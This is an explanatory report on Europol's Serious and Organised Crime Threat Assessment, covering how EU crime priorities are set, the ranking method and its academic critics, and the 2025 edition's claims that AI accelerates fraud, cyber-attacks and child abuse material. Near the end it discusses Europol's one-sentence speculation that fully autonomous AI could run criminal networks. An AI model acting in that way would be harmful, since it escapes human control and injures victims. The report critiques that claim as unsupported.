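# Europol's Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment and its warnings on AI

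## What is the SOCTA, and how does it shape the EU's crime priorities?

The EU Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment (SOCTA) is a report in which Europol, the European Union's law enforcement agency, judges which forms of organised crime threaten the Union most. Europol publishes it every four years, and national ministers in the Council of the EU draw on it to choose the crimes that police, customs and other authorities across the EU will fight together over the following four years. In the latest edition, from March 2025, Europol describes organised crime as destabilising society, growing online and "accelerated by AI and other new technologies", and names seven crime areas as the gravest threats.

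Europol serves the EU's 27 member states. *Europol in Brief* (Europol, 2025) lists a workforce of over 1,700 people from 57 countries, plus more than 300 liaison officers from member states, other countries and international organisations. The agency collects and analyses information from national investigations and supports the forces that run them. Europol says its remit includes terrorism, crimes that affect two or more member states, and crimes against a common interest covered by an EU policy.

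Europol's mandate determines what the agency treats as "serious and organised crime". The method annex to its *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) defines the scope as all crime areas under that mandate, together with the people who commit the crimes and the means they use. The 2025 edition therefore covers subjects as varied as cocaine, cyber-attacks, food fraud and the theft of cultural goods. Most of it concerns criminal networks, Europol's current term for the groups it assesses, and Europol describes their business as, at its core, "a profit-driven activity". But the agency also assesses "other criminal actors", who can include people working alone. It covers terrorism mainly where there are links with organised crime.

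### From the OCTA to the SOCTA

Before 2013 Europol wrote a narrower report, the Organised Crime Threat Assessment (OCTA), which ministers already used to set priorities. The Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on setting the EU's priorities* (2009) are based on that year's OCTA and a companion report about Russian organised crime. In the same text, ministers conceded that only national authorities could put EU priorities into practice and urged member states to find the resources, but police forces were not obliged to act on the priorities.

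The remedy was a "policy cycle", which came out of a Belgian-led project called Harmony. According to the European Commission's *EMPACT, the flagship EU instrument for cooperation* (2021), the project aimed to link European crime strategies with national ones, and political decisions with police work. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council Conclusions on the continuation of the EU Policy Cycle* (2017) records that COSI, the Council's standing committee on operational cooperation on internal security, agreed on the cycle on 5 October 2010 and that the Council adopted it on 8 November. A shortened trial cycle in 2012 and 2013 used priorities that ministers had agreed in June 2011, before any SOCTA existed. The first SOCTA was ready in time for the first full cycle.

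| Edition | Published | Subtitle | Council agreed priorities | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOCTA 2013 | March 2013 | none | 6–7 June 2013 | 2014–2017 |
| SOCTA 2017 | 9 March 2017 | Crime in the age of technology | 18 May 2017 | 2018–2021 |
| SOCTA 2021 | April 2021 | A corrupting influence | 26 May 2021 | 2022–2025 |
| SOCTA 2025 | 18 March 2025 | The changing DNA of serious and organised crime | 13 June 2025 | 2026–2029 |

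In 2021 the Council made the cycle permanent and named the whole of it EMPACT (European Multidisciplinary Platform Against Criminal Threats). Until then the name had covered only the operational side, where investigators from different countries work together.

### Who decides what

An EMPACT cycle has four steps, and Europol leads only the first, the assessment. The Council of the EU's *Council Conclusions on the continuation of the EU Policy Cycle* (2017) sets a timetable in which COSI approves the "customer requirements", meaning what the member states want from the report, and then the method Europol uses to rank crimes. For the 2025 edition, the requirements dated from June 2023 and the method from November 2023. Member states supply much of the data and can comment on the text and propose amendments before publication. Europol then gives a list of key threats, the crime areas that rank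 highest under the method, and recommends them as priorities, but it has no formal say in the choice after that.

In the second step, politicians set the priorities. The Commission and the Presidency (the member state that chairs the Council for six months, Poland in early 2025) draft a policy advisory document. The European Commission (2022) describes this document as "mainly based on" the SOCTA's recommendations, but the drafters also weigh other strategies and assessments. The Commission can also bring its own views, and in 2017 it used a progress report on security policy to set out what it thought the priorities should be. Member states discuss the document, COSI prepares draft conclusions, and the home affairs ministers adopt them, at which point the chosen crime areas become EU crime priorities.

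The third step begins once the priorities are adopted. Member states and EU agencies first agree on a general strategic plan with goals common to all priorities, such as financial investigation or training. They then write an operational action plan for each priority or part of one. These plans used to last one year and now last two. COSI adopts them and monitors the work. Only a member state can lead a plan as its "driver", but an EU agency such as Europol can be a co-driver. Member states choose which plans to join, so a priority does not commit all 27 to the same effort.

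The Council of the EU (2025) credits EMPACT actions in 2024 with over 12,000 arrests and €1 billion in seizures. These totals indicate the volume of work, but not how many of the arrests national forces would have made anyway.

The last step is an independent evaluation, which the Commission organises towards the end of each cycle. The results go to the Council and inform the next cycle. Because some criminal markets can change a lot in four years, the Council also asks Europol for an interim report on new and changing threats.

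### The 2025 round

In March 2025 Europol named seven key threats. Three take place mainly online: cyber-attacks, fraud schemes and the sexual exploitation of children. The other four are physical trades that cross borders: drugs, firearms, illegal waste and the smuggling of migrants. In June ministers adopted seven priorities, but the matching number is a coincidence. The two lists differ, as the Council of the EU's *Council conclusions on the enhancement of EMPACT and on EU crime priorities* (2025) shows. They are easy to confuse, and Europol's own leaflet for the new cycle, *EMPACT Cycle 2026-2029*, presents the Council's seven as priorities that the SOCTA "identifies". The table also includes the ten priorities of the previous cycle, some split into their parts.

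| Priority in 2022–2025 | Key threat in SOCTA 2025? | Place in 2026–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Yes | Part of a new priority, "fastest growing crimes in the online sphere" |
| Child sexual exploitation | Yes, chiefly online | Part of the same online priority |
| Online fraud (under fraud, economic and financial crimes) | Yes | Part of the same online priority |
| Drug trafficking | Yes | Own priority |
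| Migrant smuggling | Yes | Merged with human trafficking |
| Firearms trafficking | Yes | Own priority, widened to explosives |
| Environmental crime | Waste crime only | Own priority, with a focus on waste |
| Trafficking in human beings | No | Merged with migrant smuggling |
| VAT fraud, excise fraud, counterfeiting (under fraud, economic and financial crimes) | No | Economic and financial crimes, with customs fraud added |
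| High-risk criminal networks | Not a crime area | "Most threatening criminal networks and individuals" |
| Money laundering (under fraud, economic and financial crimes) | No | No separate plan; moved under criminal networks |
| Organised property crime | No | No separate plan; possible actions under criminal networks |

Ministers kept all seven of the threats Europol identified, but grouped the three online crimes under one heading and broadened two of the others. For instance, Europol had singled out waste crime, while the Council kept environmental crime in all its forms as a priority and asked for a specific focus on waste. That priority no longer mentions wildlife trafficking, which the 2022–2025 version named alongside waste.

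The additions matter more for judging Europol's influence. The SOCTA has chapters or sections on human trafficking, VAT fraud, excise and customs fraud, and counterfeiting, but Europol did not rank them among the key threats. The Council still gave each an action plan. By contrast, ministers took the content of the priority on criminal networks largely from Europol's analysis. Europol devotes a chapter to five tactics that criminals share across markets: money laundering, the abuse of legal businesses, corruption, violence and the recruitment of young people. All five appear in that priority's aim.

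Most of this was settled before the ministers met. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council conclusions on the enhancement of EMPACT* (2025), which the Presidency sent to COSI on 15 May, already had the same seven priorities with the same parts, and only the wording changed after that. The priorities were chosen in the eight weeks after the SOCTA came out, while the Presidency and the Commission drafted their advisory document and discussed it with the member states.

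The adopted text treats AI as a cross-cutting theme. AI is neither a priority nor part of one, and the term does not appear in the aims that ministers set for individual crimes. Earlier in the text, the Council of the EU repeats Europol's finding that AI and other new technologies, such as blockchain and quantum computing, strongly accelerate organised crime. Ministers ask for "special emphasis" on this, and on destabilisation and the move online, in the general strategic plan and in the action plans for the different crimes. AI has no driver or action plan of its own, so the attention it gets depends on what the people who write the other plans include.

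Ministers followed Europol in not making AI a separate priority. The agency's key threats are crime areas, and it presented AI as something that speeds up many crimes, so its list had no AI entry for the Council to accept or refuse. The cycle's format would still allow one. Document fraud is also a means to other crimes, and it was a full priority in 2018–2021. For 2022–2025 the Council made it a common goal across all priorities because it is "a key enabler for many crimes", according to a press text reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Fight against organised crime*. In the 2026–2029 priorities it is a point of attention under migrant smuggling.

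### Do the priorities follow the assessment?

Evaluators have reported on EMPACT three times, but none of the three official accounts cited here reports a test of whether ministers choose what Europol recommends. From the first evaluation, which covered mid-2013 to mid-2016, the Council of the EU concluded that the cycle had improved cooperation and built trust but needed less paperwork. The European Commission reports that the second, in 2020, found EMPACT relevant and effective. In the same paper, it admits that EMPACT's impact on organised crime "remains relatively small" and blames perceived complexity, uneven participation and thin funding. According to the Council, the third found substantial added value but persistent problems with funding and commitment. The full text of the third, the Council's *Evaluation study on the EMPACT cycle 2022-2025* (2024), was marked LIMITE, which the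 Council uses for internal documents.

The Council of the EU's *State of play of the implementation of the roadmap* (2022), which follows up on the 2020 evaluation, includes advice to give every priority at least one action plan and to avoid having too many priorities, if necessary by grouping several plans under one priority. The drop from ten priorities to seven seems to reflect that advice, while the number of action plans fell only from 15 to 13.

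Those plans allow a rough test of the SOCTA's influence. All seven of Europol's key threats for 2025 already had a plan in the 2022–2025 cycle, so the fact that ministers kept them does not show that the SOCTA changed anyone's mind. The threats may have persisted, or the police units and ministries that work on them may have defended their place among the priorities. The plans that ministers dropped are more informative. Eight of the 15 old plans dealt with what Europol would name as key threats in 2025, and all eight survived. The two that were dropped, on money laundering and organised property crime, were among the other seven. This fits the idea that a place on Europol's list protects a crime area, but two cuts are weak evidence, because two plans picked at random would both have missed Europol's list one time in five. The remaining five plans, including those on human trafficking and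 VAT fraud, survived without matching a key threat.

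## How does Europol decide which crimes threaten the EU most?

Europol's analysts rate crimes, and the groups that commit them, against a fixed list of indicators, then use the ratings to produce a ranking. The Council of the European Union's *Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment (SOCTA)* (2012) gives the clearest public account of the method. Europol developed it with experts from member states and partner organisations, and COSI validated it on 25 June 2012. Europol has since revised the method but kept its four steps: the focus (what to assess), the tools (the indicators), the analysis and the result.

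### The 2012 method

The assessment focuses on organised crime groups, crime areas such as drug trafficking, and the wider environment. To report a group, member states had to apply criteria based on a 2008 EU law. A group needed more than two people who worked together over a prolonged period, internationally, for profit or another material benefit. They also had to be suspected or convicted of offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The criteria for "serious crime" outside such groups were much looser. One person could commit it, and it was defined as activity "deemed serious, i.e. worth reporting", so what counted depended largely on the judgement of the person filling in the form.

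The tools are 33 indicators.

| What analysts assess | Indicators in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Crime groups (16) | Nationality, country of birth, size, profit, financial and other resources, expertise, cooperation with other groups, modus operandi (way of working), international dimension, number of crime areas, structure, adaptability, countermeasures against police, corruption, use of legal businesses, violence against outsiders |
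| Crime areas (11) | Extent, value, availability of resources, supply and demand, number of groups active, evolution (growth or decline), international dimension, links to other crimes, modus operandi, innovation, social tolerance |
| Effects on society (6) | Physical and psychological, political, financial and economic, social, technological, environmental |

The drafters acknowledged that the effects are hard to measure and that data are often missing, so the result will often "remain an estimation".

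Analysts also study "crime-relevant factors", developments in society that help or hinder crime, such as wider access to the internet. They use horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change, with a panel of experts who give structured forecasts. Police work is one of the factors. Police learn most about the crimes they already investigate, and the drafters wanted analysts to allow for this so that each assessment would not just repeat information about existing priorities.

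Europol starts with its own files, sends questionnaires to member states and partners to fill the gaps, and adds open sources such as research and press reports. Under the 2012 scheme, analysts grade the source and the information separately and discard anything below a set grade. Europol's own information automatically gets the top grade. Information from member states gets nearly the same treatment unless there is an explicit reason to lower its grade, while open sources can get any grade. If an open source contradicts a member state, analysts check with that state.

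In the analysis, each group type and crime area receives a rating of high, medium, low, nil or unknown on every indicator. Analysts use the ratings to list current threats, then add future ones from the horizon scan. If the list does not make the key threats obvious, they turn to a second scale, which fixes how much each indicator matters. The SOCTA Advisory Group, in which member states sit alongside EU bodies, set these values by comparing indicators in pairs. For crime areas, international dimension and profit have a high value, innovation, evolution and the number of active groups a medium one, and availability of resources, social tolerance and links to other crimes a low one. Extent, supply and demand, and modus operandi have no value at all. (Profit is not in fact one of the 11 indicators for crime areas. The nearest is "value".)

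The drafters illustrate this with two invented types of group. Type X is large and violent, works in several crime areas and bribes police officers. Type Y is small and highly specialised, and sells services to other criminals.

| Indicator | How much it matters | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| International dimension | High | High | High |
| Corruption | High | High | Nil |
| Multiple crime areas | Medium | High | High |
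| Use of legal businesses | Medium | High | Nil |
| Resources | Medium | Medium | No rating |
| Adaptability | Medium | Unknown | No rating |
| Expertise | Low | Medium | High |
| Cooperation | Low | Low | Medium |
| Countermeasures | Low | Medium | Low |
| Violence against outsiders | Low | High | Nil |

Type X becomes the priority because it rates high on both of the indicators that matter most, while Y rates nil on corruption. The drafters say that the values serve to combine all the ratings into one threat score, but also that they are an indication and "not an absolute weighting", and there is no formula for combining them. The example doesn't test the method much, since X would come out ahead even if every indicator mattered equally. It remains unclear how analysts would choose between types with similar ratings.

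The only worked example in the method that COSI validated also contradicts itself. The physical effect of X is low at one point and high at another, and the financial effect of Y changes from medium to nil. X has no corruption rating in the first round, yet a high corruption rating for X helps decide the outcome. These errors don't prove that Europol makes such mistakes with real data.

The result is a list of recommended priorities. Each was supposed to come with an "argument map" setting out the evidence and the pros and cons of choosing it. The 2025 edition contains no such maps, and its conclusion gives each key threat only a few sentences.

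### What changed for 2025

The previous edition, Europol's *EU Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment 2021* (2021), already divided indicators into two kinds. Threat indicators count towards the ranking, while descriptive indicators only help analysts describe a crime. Europol kept this division in the 2025 edition, whose Annex II has 55 entries in six sets. Thirty of those entries are threat indicators, including one that appears twice.

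Europol used three kinds of data for the 2025 assessment. The first was data it already held, largely from national investigations. For the second, member states and non-EU countries filled in questionnaires on criminal networks and crime areas, and other partners also contributed. Europol does not say how many questionnaires it received for 2025, but it received almost 4,000 in 2021. The third was open sources, with research and advice on method from a group of academics.

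Europol also invited companies to contribute to the second layer for the first time, through its advisory groups. Their information could matter a good deal for cyber-attacks and online fraud, because banks and security firms see attacks that victims never report to the police. Some of those firms also sell protection against such attacks, so it would help to know which findings rest on their information, but Annex II does not identify them.

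Europol builds the 2025 ranking from three elements:

- the current threat, based on threat indicators for the crime area, the criminals, their infrastructure and their geographical reach
- the future evolution of the crime area, based on expected changes in the wider environment
- the impact, which covers finance and the economy, society, health, security, politics and the physical environment

The weight of each element and the scores of the crime areas are not public. Europol did print high, medium and low weights in the first SOCTA in 2013, and the criminologist Edwards (2016) reproduces them in *Actors, Scripts, Scenes and Scenarios*. In 2021 the agency said that such weights existed but did not list them, and the 2025 annex does not mention them. The Austrian parliament's register lists later versions of the full method, the Council of the European Union's *European Union Serious and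 Organised Crime Threat Assessment (EU SOCTA) 2025* (2023), as LIMITE. The customer requirements are also marked LIMITE, as was the 2012 method, though the civil liberties group Statewatch hosts a copy of the latter.

### Where AI can enter the ranking

No indicator is specifically about AI. The two that mention technology most directly are descriptive, so they do not count when Europol decides which crimes threaten the EU most, but AI could affect the ratings on several others. Europol has not published how it rated any of the indicators, so the last column below gives only plausible ways AI could affect them.

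| Indicator in 2025 | Counts towards the ranking? | How AI could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation and new technologies | No | Background on what AI makes possible |
| Use of technological and digital infrastructure | No | Description of the AI services that criminals use |
| Level of sophistication of tools used | Yes | A network adopts more capable software |
| Adaptability | Yes | A network changes its methods or targets faster |
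| Evolution | Yes | A crime area is already growing because of AI |
| Future evolution | Yes | Analysts expect AI to make a crime area grow |

Criminals' use of AI can therefore move a crime up the list only if it results in better tools, faster growth, greater harm or a worse forecast. The forecast may offer the most scope for AI to affect a rating, because analysts can raise the rating based on what they expect AI to do. For example, Europol expects online fraud to outpace other types of organised crime, partly because of AI.

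The same development could also count several times, for instance under tools, evolution and future evolution. Analysts may correct for this, but outsiders cannot check without knowing the weights.

Technology could affect the ranking more directly in 2012, when innovation within a crime area counted with a medium value and technological harm was one of the six effects. By 2021, neither was a threat indicator.

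### The academic criticism

Most of the detailed criticism is about the older OCTA, and the 2012 redesign addressed some of it. The first complaint was secrecy. Van Duyne (2007) reviewed the first edition in *OCTA 2006* and found no way to trace its conclusions back to evidence. Europol had refused his request for a blank copy of the questionnaire.

Van Duyne and Vander Beken managed to obtain the 2006 and 2007 forms under the Dutch freedom of information act, after a refusal and an appeal that went up to the minister of justice. *The incantations of the EU organised crime policy making* (2008) reports that the questions were ambiguous, that the 2007 form had more than 50 explanatory footnotes, and that the two forms differed too much for the answers to be comparable. They found no documented procedure for turning the answers into an assessment.

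Europol now publishes its indicators and an outline of the procedure, which is progress. The best official defence of what it still withholds is a passage in the 2012 method that distinguishes intelligence analysis from science. According to that passage, researchers want knowledge, whereas analysts want to make police action effective, and their work requires speed, secrecy and trust. That is a good reason to protect informants and open cases, but it is hard to see how it justifies withholding the weights given to the indicators. Van Duyne had already argued against keeping the questionnaires secret, since criminals learn nothing from a blank form.

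Van Duyne and Vander Beken raise the deeper objection that Europol had nothing well defined to count. They argue that a likelihood is a number of cases out of a total, so an analyst needs to know what a case is. The EU criteria of the time listed 11 features of organised crime. A group had to meet four mandatory ones and any two of the other seven, but many of the features were vague or overlapped. They concluded that statements about risk have no substance without a clear unit to count.

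Europol has mostly avoided this problem rather than solved it. Its analysts rate threats instead of calculating likelihoods, and since at least 2021 the number of groups in a crime area has been a descriptive indicator, so a dubious count no longer feeds directly into the ranking. But analysts still have to decide what a criminal network is before they can rate its profits or tools, and Annex II neither defines the term nor explains what separates a "high" rating from a "medium" one. Two countries could report similar gangs differently without readers knowing.

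Van Duyne and Vander Beken also complained that the OCTA muddled three different exercises: assessing what criminals can and want to do, assessing the harm they cause, and studying weak points in society. The redesign dealt with this complaint fairly well by giving crime groups, effects and crime-relevant factors their own places in the method. Europol still assesses current threat and impact separately before combining them.

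The 2007 Organised Crime Threat Assessment (OCTA) had no conclusion about which crimes were most threatening, and van Duyne and Vander Beken noticed that ministers that year copied their list of criminal markets from the previous edition. Europol fixed this problem in 2013, when it was first required to name the key threats to the EU.

The assessment is hard to prove wrong. Van Duyne quotes the first OCTA's prediction that criminal groups will "continue to exploit new market opportunities", which could hardly turn out false. The list of key threats for 2025 is more specific, since Europol includes waste crime and leaves out human trafficking. But without scores, outsiders can't tell whether that decision was close. The forecast about online fraud is also specific, but in its conclusion Europol gives no date or measure for testing it.

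Even with perfect data, ranking crimes would involve value judgements, such as how much illegal waste is as bad as one smuggled rifle. In *Organised crime threat assessments*, Zoutendijk (2010) reviewed several national and international assessments and found that most lacked the detail needed to judge whether their definitions were reliable and valid. He also argued that deciding what counts as a threat is essentially a normative decision, which analysts and scientists should not make alone. Europol had made a similar point in the 2006 OCTA, quoted by Edwards, where it acknowledged that weighing crime areas against one another has less to do with analysis than with "value statements".

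The SOCTA partly meets Zoutendijk's demand, because representatives of member states and EU bodies help set the weights and ministers choose the final priorities. But he also wanted the value judgements to be acknowledged, and Europol is less open about them than it was in 2013. Readers of that year's edition could see that Europol gave corruption more weight than violence, and could object. In the 2025 edition, Europol refers only to an "agreed prioritisation mechanism".

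Edwards criticises the SOCTA itself, calling its indicators a "potpourri", a mixture of factors that does not explain why serious crimes happen. He would start from the "script" of each crime, the sequence of steps needed to carry it out, and ask what makes each step possible. This would help in assessing AI by showing which steps it makes easier and which still need people.

He also warns that assessments based mainly on police information can become self-referential, because police report the crimes they already look for and the assessment then recommends that they keep looking for them. This danger was recognised when the 2012 method was drafted, and Europol has since added companies and more academic research to its sources. Yet for the 2021 edition the agency treated changes in the flow of operational data as a sign of threats, and that flow depends partly on what police choose to investigate.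 Law enforcement activity is still an indicator, but only a descriptive one, and Europol does not explain how analysts correct for it. Self-reference is probably the most serious of the criticisms that survive. It would also fit the fact that all seven key threats of 2025 already had an EMPACT action plan.

Academics who work with Europol have been less critical. Edwards recounts that three of them, responding to the method in the 2013 edition, called the analysis "thorough and competent". They also warned that forecasts built on past data prepare police for past threats, and that threat assessment would have to become faster and more flexible.

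The 2025 edition ends with a reflection by seven members of its Academic Advisory Group. They call the report a "strategic asset" with an accepted method and praise Europol's openness to feedback. They also ask for more peer-reviewed research, established theory and expertise from other disciplines, and say that "clear and consistent definitions" are essential. The reflection is not independent, because members of the group contributed research and advice on the method. But two of the seven have helped write critical work on the subject. Michael Levi co-wrote the 2008 article from which Edwards takes the warning about self-reference, and Letizia Paoli co-wrote a history that called organised crime a "vague and ambiguous catchphrase". The group's request for better definitions repeats more politely what van Duyne and Vander Beken wrote 17 years earlier. Europol has agreed to involve academics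 in refining the method for the next edition.

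## What does the 2025 edition say AI does for organised crime?

In March 2025, AI became one of the main forces that Europol sees changing organised crime. It does not appear in the key findings of the 2013, 2017 or 2021 editions of the SOCTA, although technology was already a theme. In Europol's *EU Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2013), technology mainly meant the internet. In 2017 Europol put technology in the subtitle and wrote about encrypted messages, online markets and cheap drones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Technology Plays Role in Every Aspect of Crime, Europol Says* quotes the agency's view that criminals' use of technology was "perhaps, the greatest challenge" for police worldwide. Europol's *SOCTA 2017* (2017) also mentions predictive software driven by big data, but as a tool for the police. The 2021 key findings covered encryption, social media, instant messaging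 and the online trade in criminal tools and expertise.

In 2025 Europol writes that AI and other new technologies amplify the "speed, reach, and sophistication" of criminal operations. It made a similar claim in 2013, when it wrote that the internet let criminals reach a large pool of victims, hide their activities and commit a wide range of crimes faster and on a much larger scale. AI adds to this older argument because software can now do work that used to take a skilled person.

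### Less skill, less labour

Europol calls AI a "catalyst for crime" because it lowers the skill that some crimes require and makes some new ones possible. It also calls AI a "driver for criminal efficiency" because it automates work and so lets criminals reach more people. This general argument fits on one page, and three of the page's seven paragraphs are about other technologies, such as cryptocurrency and quantum computing.

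Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, can supply some of the skill that criminals used to need. A criminal abroad who wanted to defraud people in Finland needed someone who could write good Finnish, and one who wanted to attack a computer system needed someone who could write malware (harmful software), or the money to buy it. Europol says generative AI has "drastically reduced the barriers to entry for digital crimes". It also makes new crimes possible, mostly through synthetic media, meaning images, sound or video that AI has made or altered. With a cloned voice or a live video deepfake, a criminal can pass as a particular person during a conversation, so phoning someone or seeing their face is no longer a safe way to check who they are.

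But the barriers were already falling, because criminals have sold each other tools and services for years. Europol gives the example of LockBit, a group that dealt in ransomware, which locks or steals a victim's data to extort payment. A core team wrote the software and ran the website, while hundreds of "affiliates" carried out the attacks and kept about three-quarters of the ransoms on average. By 2022 LockBit was the most widely deployed ransomware in the world. Its affiliates did not need to know how to write ransomware, and Europol describes no role for AI in the case. So when a newcomer carries out a sophisticated attack, AI is only one possible explanation.

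Europol says that AI lets criminals reach more victims and be more targeted, with fewer resources, presumably because it reduces the labour of tailoring messages. Before AI, sending a million identical emails took little work, but writing to each victim personally took a lot, so fraudsters had to choose between many crude approaches and a few careful ones. Software that can write a different message for every target makes that choice less necessary.

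Police data should show more newcomers if AI mostly replaces skill, and more victims per established network if it mostly saves labour. Europol has no figures on either, and its examples of the two effects overlap. It lists multilingual messages under the catalyst effect and automated phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) under efficiency, though one campaign could easily involve both.

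### Crime by crime

Europol calls the scale of online fraud unprecedented and attributes it to advances in automation and AI. It explains AI's role most clearly for business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a company's email to redirect payments. They break into an employee's mailbox, study the correspondence, set up a lookalike account and send a false invoice with a changed bank account number. A large language model, an AI system that produces text, can quickly imitate the company's writing style to make the request convincing. Criminals also now use deepfakes in "CEO fraud", where someone posing as the boss presses an employee to transfer money urgently.

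Edwards advises breaking a crime into steps, and the steps AI helps most with here are the message and the impersonation. Criminals still need somewhere to send the money, and Europol describes them recruiting "money mules" for this, often young people found through social media and gaming platforms. Europol also says that "AI-driven automation" makes laundering more anonymous, but doesn't explain how.

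Romance fraud takes time, because the criminal has to keep up a false relationship until the victim trusts them enough to send money. AI can write the script, translate it, and provide a voice or a face. Europol says these tools "will all continue to enhance" such schemes, which implies that some criminals already use them, but it gives no example. It also expects deepfakes and automation to speed up investment fraud, which already relies heavily on online advertising. It doesn't say what the deepfakes would show, though fake endorsements by well-known people seem the obvious use.

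Fraudsters also target governments. In several countries, people now apply for subsidies and benefits online, and fewer staff look at each application. Europol warns that fraudsters may use AI to produce fake identities and supporting documents quickly and cheaply. It says AI could also be used to produce false customs papers.

Europol reports that criminals use AI-generated content in phishing, and that AI tools, combined with leaked source code, have sped up the development of new ransomware. It says that at later stages of a cyber-attack, AI could also find software flaws to exploit, sort stolen data to identify valuable files, and negotiate the ransom. Criminals otherwise have to spend time sorting files and negotiating with each victim, so a small group could handle many more attacks at once if AI could do all three jobs.

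Europol is most definite about the effects AI has already had when it discusses child sexual abuse material. Offenders use generative AI to create new material and alter existing images, which Europol says "multiplies the volume" online. It also says that AI tools help offenders groom children convincingly. Synthetic images make police work harder too, because investigators who study imagery to identify victims and offenders have more to go through and may not know whether there is a real child to find.

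In crimes that depend on physical goods, nearly all the uses of AI Europol describes are still to come. It expects AI to improve designs for 3D-printed weapons and make it easier to learn how to convert firearms. It expects counterfeiters to use AI to reduce errors and automate production, and makers of illicit medicines to use it in manufacturing tablets. In the conclusion, Europol describes uses of AI in the physical key threats as "on the horizon". The sections on drug trafficking, migrant smuggling and waste crime, three of the seven key threats, do not mention AI.

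### What is happening and what is forecast

Europol switches between present and future tense, often within a paragraph, so readers can easily mistake a forecast for a finding. The table sorts some of the main claims by what Europol asserts.

| Claim | Crime area | Status | Source cited for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use deepfakes to impersonate company bosses | Business email compromise | Reported as happening | Europol's own cybercrime report, 2024 |
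| Criminals use AI-generated content in phishing | Cyber-attacks | Reported as happening | None |
| AI tools have sped up the development of new ransomware | Cyber-attacks | Reported as happening | None |
| AI multiplies the volume of abuse material online | Child sexual exploitation | Reported as happening | None for the volume |
| AI video tools will probably improve as fast as image tools did | Child sexual exploitation | Projected | Internet Watch Foundation, 2024 |
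| AI will play a growing role in attackers' methods | Cyber-attacks | Projected | None |
| AI will improve designs for 3D-printed weapons | Firearms | Projected | None |
| Autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks run entirely by AI | Organised crime in general | Speculative | None |

The assessment's summaries describe criminals as further along with AI than some of its chapters do. The general page on AI says that cybercriminals "leverage AI for attack automation, social engineering, and bypassing security measures", but the chapter on cyber-attacks says that AI "will start playing an increasingly important role" as it improves. On firearms, an overview says that technologies including AI "lower access barriers", but the firearms section describes AI's effects only as future ones. Europol reports that printed guns seem to be spreading, but attributes this to weapon designs already circulating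 online and easy access to printers.

The assessment's most dramatic claim is that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks", which would mark "a new era in organised crime". Europol gives the idea one sentence, with no date or explanation of how it might happen. It doesn't define "fully autonomous" or say who would own the proceeds. Such a network would have to find victims, receive money and launder it, and for many crimes it would also have to hire or bribe people.

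The sentence is also hard to reconcile with Europol's own account of criminal networks. Europol describes groups held together by family ties, shared origins and a common language, and treats that cohesion as a reason they survive arrests and the loss of members. This doesn't rule out criminal networks run by AI, perhaps in purely online crime, where personal trust matters less. But Europol doesn't make that argument, and the claim should carry less weight than the report of deepfakes in CEO fraud.

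### The evidence in the 2025 edition

The general page on AI has no endnotes and no numbers. Four of the edition's 75 endnotes support a statement about AI, and three of those cite Europol's own publications. Two cite the same press release, and the third cites the 2024 Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA), Europol's separate and more frequent report on cybercrime, for the use of deepfakes in CEO fraud. The only outside source is a July 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to get child sexual abuse imagery removed from the internet. Europol cites it on the progress of AI video tools.

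Europol can't cite police files and questionnaires in the normal way, so it may have had evidence even where it gives no endnotes. It can still publish figures, though. It reports that two-thirds of criminal networks use violence or intimidation, and in 2021 it reported that over 80% used legal businesses and almost 60% engaged in corruption. It gives no figure, even a rough one, for the share that use AI, and may not have had one, since AI has no indicator of its own.

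Europol uses some of its evidence to show that crime has increased, not that AI caused the increase. It cites the 2024 threat report of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to show that cyber-attacks have increased. In the same passage it offers several causes other than AI, including more complex digital systems, users with poor digital skills and better tools for sale on criminal markets. It also thinks that phones' ease of use and large storage probably explain why people exchange child abuse material more often than in the past. Saying that AI has "accelerated" crime implies that crime would have grown more slowly without it, but Europol never tries to separate AI's effect from that of other causes.

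AI plays a part in one of the edition's 18 boxed case examples. In that case, police in several countries arrested 25 people in February 2025 in an operation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The main suspect, a Danish national, ran an online platform where he distributed material he had produced with AI. Users made a symbolic payment and received a password. About 1,500 subscribers belonged to a community that exchanged advice on using the technology and avoiding detection. Europol, which calls the case one of the first of its kind, announced the arrests on 28 February, less than three weeks before the SOCTA came out.

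The case is good evidence for the catalyst argument, because one man could apparently produce and supply this material to users around the world. It is weaker evidence about organised crime, since the symbolic fee suggests that profit was not the main motive. It also does not show that AI made an existing criminal network more efficient.

The 2025 edition makes strong claims about AI in online fraud, but it mentions no use of AI in its boxed example, JuicyFields. This investment scheme sold shares in growing medicinal cannabis. An "e-grower" could buy a plant for at least €50 and was supposed to earn high profits when the crop was sold. About 500,000 people took part, and at first they received their returns. In July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the organisers deleted the company's social media profiles and locked users out of their accounts. Victims reported losses of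 around €645 million. Europol attributes the scheme's credibility to its physical offices, staff and appearances at cannabis events.

JuicyFields shows that online fraud could grow very large without the tools Europol is warning about. Europol announced nine arrests in the case in April 2024, 21 months after the scheme collapsed. At that pace, few frauds using the voice cloning and language models of 2023 and 2024 would have led to arrests by March 2025, so the absence of an AI fraud case is weak evidence that such fraud was rare.

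## How was the AI warning received, and does later evidence support it?

Europol presented the 2025 SOCTA in The Hague on 18 March, and the news agencies led with AI. Corder (2025), in *Europol warns AI is making organized crime 'more precise and devastating'*, wrote for the Associated Press that AI was "turbocharging" organised crime. The quoted words in the headline came from Catherine De Bolle, then Europol's executive director, who was describing AI-driven cyber-attacks, not organised crime as a whole. She still went further than the SOCTA's chapter on cyber-attacks, which presented AI's larger role as a forecast.

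Fortune republished the article under a longer and more misleading headline, in which AI creates synthetic media "that propagates violence and normalizes corruption". Europol had written that about organised crime in general, but the headline combined it with a separate passage on deepfakes.

The article's one concrete example is a cyber-attack that forced a hospital to stop work for hours, described by Maciej Duszczyk, a Polish interior ministry official. Corder reports that Duszczyk said AI had boosted the attack, but doesn't explain how.

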